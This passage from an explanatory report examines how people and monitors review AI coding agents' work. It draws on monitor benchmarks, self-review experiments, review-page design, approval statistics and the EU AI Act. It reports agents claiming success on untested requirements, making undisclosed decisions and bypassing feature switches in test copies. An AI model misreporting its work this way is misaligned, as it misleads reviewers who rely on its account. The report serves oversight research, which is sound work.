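Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark for such monitors, AgentMonBench. It has three tests with 100 examples each, all about software:

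- **SpecGAP** removes about five conditions from the document that describes what a program should do, and leaves the program alone. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer asks for. For example, the document might have lost the rule for scoring unanswered questions in an evaluation, which can reverse the ranking of the models being compared.
- **SilentSwap** keeps the document and changes the program in five places, such as by replacing an exact comparison with a looser one. Every change leaves the project's existing tests passing. A special test, hidden from the monitor, confirms that the behaviour really is different.
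- **FeedbackTrace** uses real coding sessions from *SWE-chat* in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The session stops just before the objection, and the monitor has to identify the decision that caused it.

Sun and colleagues also propose the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which organizes material for the monitor to read. An ordinary program builds the graph without a language model. For a finished run, it groups each user request with the actions the agent took in response and what the agent then told the user. For code, it groups each result with the conditions and operations that lead to it. It then links related groups, for instance where one function calls another, and keeps references to the original lines or log entries throughout. The monitor still has to make the judgement.

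In the shop's run, the graph would put the instruction next to the agent's tests and its claim of success, but the monitor would still have to notice that half of the instruction had no test.

Eight models took the tests, and the table gives the best score on each, out of 1.

| Test | What the score measures | Best with the raw material | Best with the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | Finding the missing conditions without raising irrelevant ones | 0.494 | 0.558 |
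| SilentSwap | Overlap between the lines the monitor named and the lines that changed | 0.560 | 0.708 |
| FeedbackTrace | Share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one correct piece of evidence | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The graph helped in most comparisons. But in 39 of the 100 real sessions, even the best monitors cited no correct evidence, although they had been told that each session contained one decision to find. The graph also helped models find where something had happened more than it helped them understand what had happened. On SilentSwap, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score for locating the changed lines from 0.464 to 0.671, but the model's score for describing the changes correctly stayed at 0.598.

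The models may be capable of better results, because Sun and colleagues ran six of them with extended reasoning off and the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, with it set to low. Those two had the best scores on SpecGAP and SilentSwap, so the ranking may partly reflect the reasoning settings.

FeedbackTrace also can't show whether monitors find the faults that users overlook, which is where reviewers most need help. Its examples are decisions that a user noticed and objected to, so better models wouldn't remove this limit.

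### False alarms

A monitor could avoid missing anything by flagging everything, but that would save no one any time, so Sun and colleagues gave three models another set of examples, half of which contained nothing the user needed to know. These are the results for the real coding sessions, with 50 of each kind.

| Monitor | Flagged when it should, raw trace | Flagged when it shouldn't, raw trace | Flagged when it should, graph | Flagged when it shouldn't, graph |
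|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Luna found nearly all the important decisions because it gave a warning almost every time. With the graph, its warnings have an evidential weight of 94 ÷ 84, or about 1.1, so a reviewer would learn almost nothing from them. GLM-5.3's warnings have a weight of about 3.4 with the graph, up from 1.3 without it.

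Suppose one run in ten contains a decision the reviewer ought to know about. In 100 runs, GLM-5.3 with the graph would flag about 5 of the 10 that contain such a decision and 14 of the 90 that don't, so the reviewer would look at about 20 runs to find 5 of these decisions. Without the graph, she would look at 37 runs and find between 4 and 5. The graph usefully reduces the number of runs she has to look at, but half of the decisions would still be in runs the monitor didn't flag. About 6% of unflagged runs would contain one, compared with 10% of all runs, so she can't assume that an unflagged run is fine.

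Sun and colleagues also connected the graph to OpenAI's Codex, so that the agent would review its own run before reporting. They ran each of five research tasks once with the review and once without. In one task, the checks of an online service had passed because the program reused saved replies, and no request had reached the service. With the review, Codex told the user that the connection remained unverified. In another, the plan didn't specify whether accuracy or recall (the share of true cases found) mattered more. Without the review, Codex chose a setting that raised accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80 and cut recall from 1.00 to 0.33. With it, Codex asked the user which to favor, and the user also chose accuracy.

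In all five tasks, Codex disclosed the problem only when it had the review. One run with the review and one without is weak evidence, because an agent may behave differently on a second attempt even with the same tools.

A model from another company can review an agent's work in place of self-review. In the same newsletter, Willison describes asking GPT-5.5 to review changes that Claude Fable had written for his database library. It found two faults, including a command that could report an error after saving the change. He passed both to a new Fable session, which ran experiments and confirmed them. The findings were easy to use because they included a line of code and a behaviour that anyone could test. Willison says he once thought having one model review another's work was superstitious and now does it habitually, but he doesn't count the times it finds nothing or raises a false alarm.

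None of these studies measured whether people catch more faults when they have a monitor's warnings. Sun and colleagues scored the monitors against reference answers, but earlier displays failed at the next step, when people had to turn a good warning into a good decision.

### Using the finished product

The most direct way to check a feature, such as a cancel button, is to use it. Willison writes that he never trusts a feature until he has seen it running himself, whatever the automated tests show. Using a feature is a stronger check than watching it run, because the reviewer chooses what to try. The check doesn't depend on the agent's account or choice of tests, and it requires no knowledge of the code. Some products make this easy. Cursor's cloud agents, for example, let the reviewer take over their remote desktop.

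Wang and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers preferred to inspect the details of code, while beginners relied on explanations and on what they could observe. Trying the software directly therefore suits beginners well. It would also suit the interviewed developer who had shipped a feature in Go without being able to judge Go code, though it would only show that the feature worked in the cases that developer tried.

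Using the software directly has some of the same limits as looking at a screenshot. The page may not match what the warehouse has received, so the developer would also need to check the warehouse's queue. She won't notice a change to the payment code unless it affects something she happens to do.

The copy of the program may also differ from the one customers will use. Agents fill test copies with invented data and sometimes bypass the switch that hides a feature. If the agent prepared the copy, the developer is testing the agent's setup as well as its code. She could remove some of that doubt by creating a new order herself and marking it as shipped.

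People miss errors even when they can check whatever they want. The HANSEL participants who had only source links could open any website and redo the whole task, and many did, but they still failed to correct 11 of the 28 faulty answers in the five minutes they had.

### A review page for the cancel button

A single page could combine these designs, so that each covers some of what the others leave out. It might look like this for the shop's first, faulty version of the button.

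| On the page, from top to bottom | What the developer finds there | Where the design comes from |
|---|---|---|
| An empty box for the cases she cares about | She types "not shipped yet" and "already shipped" | Forcing functions |
| The instruction, split into requirements | "Cancel before shipping: one test. Refuse after shipping: no test." | Requirement lists |
| Commands, outputs, code version and number of attempts | One cancellation request and the shop's reply | Showboat, with the record in a log that the agent can't edit |
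| A live order page, with a field for the order number | The button, ready to press on any order | HANSEL for the restored page, the storyboard for the changeable step |
| No more than two flagged decisions, each linked to the code | "An order sent in two parcels counts as not shipped until both have left" | AgentMonBench's monitors |
| A link to the whole working shop | The customer's pages, the staff pages and the warehouse queue | Direct use |
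| The 40-second video, folded away | A caption written by software: "One order, not shipped" | The agent's original report |

The box comes first because it is useful only if she fills it in before she sees what the agent tested. Otherwise she would probably copy the agent's list.

The "no test" mark must not come from the agent's account, because such accounts gave people false ticks in the Magentic-UI study. A program can produce it here from the harness's log, which contains one cancellation request, and the shop's database, which shows that the order hadn't shipped. Someone still has to connect "refuse after shipping" with that database entry. A language model could propose the connection, and the developer could correct it more easily than she could search the log.

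She sees the mark, types the number of a shipped order into the live page and presses the button. The order changes to "cancelled". She finds the fault in about two minutes without opening the video and sends the work back.

The second version refuses to cancel shipped orders most of the time. The agent's report again has a good video, but the log lists four attempts since the last edit, and the cancellation went through in one of them. The agent can't remove that attempt from the log. Even if the log held only one good attempt, the developer could still rerun the steps on several orders of her own, using a test copy so that no real customer loses a parcel.

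Researchers have tested the live page with users, but on web searches rather than software. No one has tested the whole combination, which might be too much. A developer running ten agents could skip the box, glance at the requirements and merge, and every extra element gives her more to skip. A shorter page would keep the box, the requirements and the live order page, because they exposed the fault.

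SpecGAP tests whether monitors can find rules in the code that nobody asked for, like the one about two parcels. The developer didn't cover that case in her instruction or in the box, and only the monitor flagged it. The best monitor scored only 0.558 out of 1 on SpecGAP. If the monitor had missed this rule, the page would have shown two satisfied requirements after the repair, and the shop would have worked every time she tried it. The fault would have appeared when a customer cancelled an order with one parcel already on the van.

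## What a human approval is worth

The people who depend on the merged cancel button, such as the warehouse staff or a colleague who builds on the code next week, know that the shop's developer approved it but not how closely she looked. For them the approval is evidence that the button works, and its value depends on how much more likely she is to approve sound work than faulty work.

### How much approved work is still faulty

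In the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, reviewers with the linked requirement list accepted all 24 right answers and 11 of the 24 wrong ones. Half of the study's answers were wrong, which is more than most people would tolerate from an agent. If 10% of 1,000 results were faulty instead, reviewers who accepted answers at the same rates would approve all 900 sound results and about 46 of the 100 faulty ones, so roughly 5% of the 946 approved results would be faulty.

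If f is the share of results that are faulty, m the share of faulty results that reviewers accept, and a the share of sound results that they accept, then

share of approved work that is faulty = f × m ÷ [f × m + (1 − f) × a]

| Faulty before review | Faulty among approved results |
|---|---|
| 50% | 31% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 1% | 0.5% |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, so no one can tell how far to trust an approval without knowing how often the agent fails at that kind of task.

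The study's approvals have an evidential weight of 100 ÷ 46, or about 2.2. The figures from Luo, Wei and colleagues gave about 2.3 for agents that passed their own work. The tasks were different, so these numbers don't show whether people or agents judge better, but they are a reason not to assume that a person's approval is much stronger evidence than an agent's approval of its own work.

If 5% of approved results are faulty, a developer who approves 40 results a month would let through two faulty ones on average, and would have an 86% chance of letting through at least one. The study was small, and its results are compatible with catch rates from roughly 35% to 72%. Those rates would put the share of faulty work among approved results between 3% and 7%.

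The real figure for a working team could lie outside that range. It could be lower, because people may catch more faults in work they asked for themselves, especially if they can try it out.

It could also be higher. This seems more likely for a busy team, because its reviewers have other work and come across fewer faults. One participant admitted to switching off mentally when using such systems, and another predicted that they would check only some of the requirements because there were so many.

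### When faults become rare

Better agents should make approvals safer because fewer faulty results reach the reviewer, but people also get worse at finding things they rarely find.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested the same effect on radiologists in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

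Reading an agent's report is not much like scanning an image, and nobody seems to have run this experiment on agents' work. If the effect does carry over, it could cancel much of the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an agent's failure rate falls from 10% to 2%, the team takes on three times as many results, and the reviewers' miss rate rises from 46% to 70%. Where reviewers used to let through about 46 faults in 1,000 results, they now let through 42 in 3,000, so customers see about as many faults as before. If the miss rate had stayed at 46%, the number would have been about 28.

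The reviewer would hardly notice any of this. She used to reject one result in 18 and now rejects one in 167, so the agent looks almost perfect to her.

The reviewer might also have good reason to check less. The two-minute test on a shipped order saved 5.7 minutes on average when one result in ten was faulty. At one in fifty, it saves about 1.1 minutes, less than the two it takes, so a reviewer who only wanted to save time would drop it. This calculation leaves out the trouble that faulty results cause customers.

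### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Output per developer did not come close to double until April 2026, the tenth month, when about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

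The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times. The average reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

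The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviewing therefore left no sign of what the reviewer had looked at. Some of those silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the share of human-reviewed changes that drew a comment fell from about 44% to 31%. A colleague can't tell this from the "approved" mark, which looks the same in both periods.

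Reviewers still cared about the changes they reviewed: AI-labelled pull requests drew about 9% more human comments than similar changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. Among changes that received a commented review, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours in total in 2026, against about 63 before the rise. Overall waiting times recovered because the company let more changes skip human review.

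Adding an automated reviewer may also create more work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that bots opened more and larger pull requests in projects that had adopted GitHub's Copilot Reviewer.

### What a flat revert rate can show

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly over the period, and the share that people merged stayed about the same. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, since if people had started approving many changes that broke the product, they would have had to undo more of them.

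The merge rate is not very informative, because the company had changed its requirements for merging pull requests. The revert rate is more informative, but it includes a fault only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change, and undoes that change instead of repairing it. The faulty cancel button would probably never be included, because the shop would learn about it from refunds and the developer would add the missing refusal in a new pull request.

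Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. He and colleagues had no access to the company's list of reported problems, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, but that doesn't cover faults that surfaced later or that somebody else repaired. AI's share of the work rose most steeply after November 2025, so many AI-written changes had been in use for less than six months when the data ended.

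Some faults give nobody a reason to undo a change. TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reports a test by 1Password's researchers in which 49.3% of AI-written security patches left at least one way to exploit the flaw. Software with such a patch would run normally, and undoing the patch would only make the software less secure.

Even a perfect count of faults in released changes wouldn't show how well people were reviewing. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers miss 46% of those, 4.6% of all changes go out faulty. If the agents improve so that only 6% of changes are faulty, but reviewers miss 77% of those, the figure is still about 4.6%. Or the comments that disappeared may never have caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case the company lost little because its approvals had not been worth much. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring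 the review itself.

### Google's pause on bug reports

As a recipient of reports, Google faced the same shortage of reviewing time. Its Open Source Software Vulnerability Reward Program pays outsiders who report security flaws in software that Google publishes, such as the Go programming language. The program's rules page, quoted in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), states that from 1 October 2026 "we are no longer accepting product vulnerabilities". In a post on X, Google attributed the pause to "a significant rise in automated submissions, the vast majority of which are not valid", but gave no numbers. The pause doesn't affect earlier reports or reports about the software supply chain, and Google promises an update in the first quarter of 2027.

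Here, sound work has become rare. Suppose that 5 reports in 100 are valid, and that Google's engineers recognise all of those and wrongly accept 5% of the rest. They would accept 5 valid reports and about 5 invalid ones, so about half of the reports they accepted would be wrong, even though they judged at least 95% of each kind correctly. They would also have to read 20 reports to find each real flaw.

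Keverenge's *Google praised AI for finding bugs* (2026) reports that Google had warned about hallucinated bugs in March. Others have closed their programs for similar reasons. TYPO3's *bug bounty program discontinued* explains that the project, which makes website software, had spent its 2026 budget and could not easily keep up with the number of reports.

Google has tried to make Chrome bug reports easier to check. SecurityWeek quotes Google's request for reports "containing only a reproducer and the necessary artifacts". A reproducer triggers the bug on demand, so an engineer can repeat the check without reading the reporter's argument. Google also cut what it pays for reports, by a factor of ten for some bugs.

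Google could stop accepting the reports because they came from strangers. A developer whose employer wants twice as many merged changes is more likely to clear her queue by approving what's in it.

### Measuring the review step

A team can't learn what its approvals are worth just by waiting for real faults to appear. In Jarmak's example, a sample of 100 ordinary items contains two defects, so missing one lowers the reviewer's measured catch rate from 100% to 50%.

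**Planted faults** let a team estimate how often its reviewers catch a fault. A colleague takes a finished change, removes something that matters, such as the check that stops shipped orders from being cancelled, and puts it in the normal queue with the agent's usual report. The software blocks the merge whatever the reviewer decides, and the colleague records the decision. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe did much the same with mammograms, and some airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real bags. If reviewers catch 54 of 100 planted faults, the true catch rate is probably between 44% and 64%. The team also has to count how often reviewers reject sound changes.

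A single catch rate can hide where the trouble is. These figures are invented:

| Kind of planted fault | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| The main flow is broken | 30 | 28 |
| A required case is missing | 30 | 9 |
| The agent changed something that nobody asked it to | 40 | 17 |
| All | 100 | 54 |

This team could rely on its approvals for main flows but not for missing cases, and giving reviewers a list of requirements might help more than asking them to be careful. Splitting the results by reviewer is riskier, because with ten reviewers each would see only ten faults, perhaps three of each kind, which is too few to tell a careless reviewer from an unlucky one.

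**Blind second reviews** use real faults to estimate how many get past review. A second person reviews some of the same changes without knowing the first verdict. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 genuine faults, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If she catches half of all faults, her 10 imply a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so both missed about 4. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. The estimate assumes that the two reviewers miss faults independently. If both read the same persuasive report, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

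The team can also recheck approved changes at random. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure:

number of audits = log(1 − d) ÷ log(1 − r)

where r is the failure rate and d the chance of detection that the team wants. If 5% of approved changes are faulty, 45 rechecks give a 90% chance of finding one. This assumes that a recheck always recognises a fault. If the second reviewer catches only 13 in 24, as in the Magentic-UI study, it takes 84.

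Bodkin and colleagues argue that "approval of AI-written output without comprehension is meaningless". The audits they propose test people instead of changes. An independent auditor at an AI company picks a piece of work and gives those responsible too little notice to cram. They then have to explain it without help from AI. If they fail, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until they have closed the gap.

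A reviewer doesn't need to understand the code to give a useful approval of a feature like a cancel button. A developer who has tried the button on several shipped orders has good evidence that it won't cancel them, even if she has never read the code. Being able to explain the code wouldn't show that she had tested it. Understanding matters more for work that nobody can test by using it, such as a change to the way a company trains its next model.

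### Costs and objections

Measuring how well reviewers catch faults takes time they are already short of. If a review takes ten minutes, 100 planted faults take about 17 hours to review, plus the time to make them. A team might reasonably spend those hours on better evidence instead, particularly if it already knows that its reviewers can't see the cases that matter. A team of two developers can't run blind reviews, but it could reopen ten approved changes a month and try the case that each report left out. If 5% of those cases fail, it has about a 40% chance of finding at least one failure each month.

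If planted faults are frequent enough to keep reviewers alert, they will raise the catch rate that the team is trying to measure. A team may welcome the alertness, but the measured rate won't apply once planting stops. Planted faults are also limited to those somebody thought of, and an engineer who overlooked shipped orders when writing the instruction is unlikely to plant a fault there. Putting old faults back into the code helps, because they are known to have got past someone.

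Reviewers may resent the tests, and if their pay depends on their catch rates, they can raise those rates by rejecting more work. Bodkin and colleagues want the results of their audits kept out of performance reviews for this sort of reason. But if the results have no consequences, a team may collect them and change nothing.

### Who answers for an approved fault

Companies also ask for approvals so that somebody is responsible. If the shop loses a van-load of parcels, the developer's name is on the merge, although the agent chose what to record and her employer chose how many changes she had to review.

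The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the system at the operator's expense. On this view, an approval by someone who can't check the work shifts the blame to them without making anyone safer.

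Some people approve work they have no means to check. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that, of 24 systems that carry out research, 83% had released their code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Reviewers may also lack the power to refuse. Jarmak separates an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead. A team can find out which it has by rejecting a change and seeing whether the change is stopped.

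The opposing view is that a named approver still deters carelessness. If no one person has to answer for a change, everyone can assume someone else checked it. An opinion article in Observer describes a failed product launch in which the manager blames the tool and the executive who approved the launch blames the analysis. Outsiders can hold the company responsible, as a Canadian tribunal did in 2024 when Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about fares, but that doesn't settle who inside the company should have checked.

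Experiments on accountability have had mixed results. Bodkin and colleagues cite work by Mosier's group as showing that people who feel accountable check more. The pilots in the earlier section checked more if they felt accountable, but making them accountable made no significant difference. But in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among participants they had made accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy.

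Both sides could be right about different approvals. When only ten minutes of the shop's lost hour fall on the developer, as in the earlier example, testing a shipped order takes her two minutes and saves her about one on average, so she skips it. If the shop makes her bear the whole hour, the test saves her 5.7 minutes on average, so she has a reason to do it. But if she can only watch the video again, doing so isn't worth her time however much responsibility she bears, and Elish's argument applies. A company that wants responsibility to deter careless approvals has to give reviewers a test that the work can fail and enough time to run it.

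### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while these are in use. Providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, must supply them in a way that enables overseers to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Overseers must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it.

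Article 26 separately requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and assessing people's credit. An agent that edits a shop's website would not normally count as high-risk, so neither article is likely to help the developer.

Staying aware of automation bias is a modest aim, since Skitka's training about such errors reduced commission errors only slightly and didn't reduce omission errors. The requirement that overseers be able to reverse an output is probably worth more, because it lets them refuse it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify well how much overseers have to understand, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. Its closest provision to a second review covers systems that identify people remotely from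 biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some policing and border control.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.
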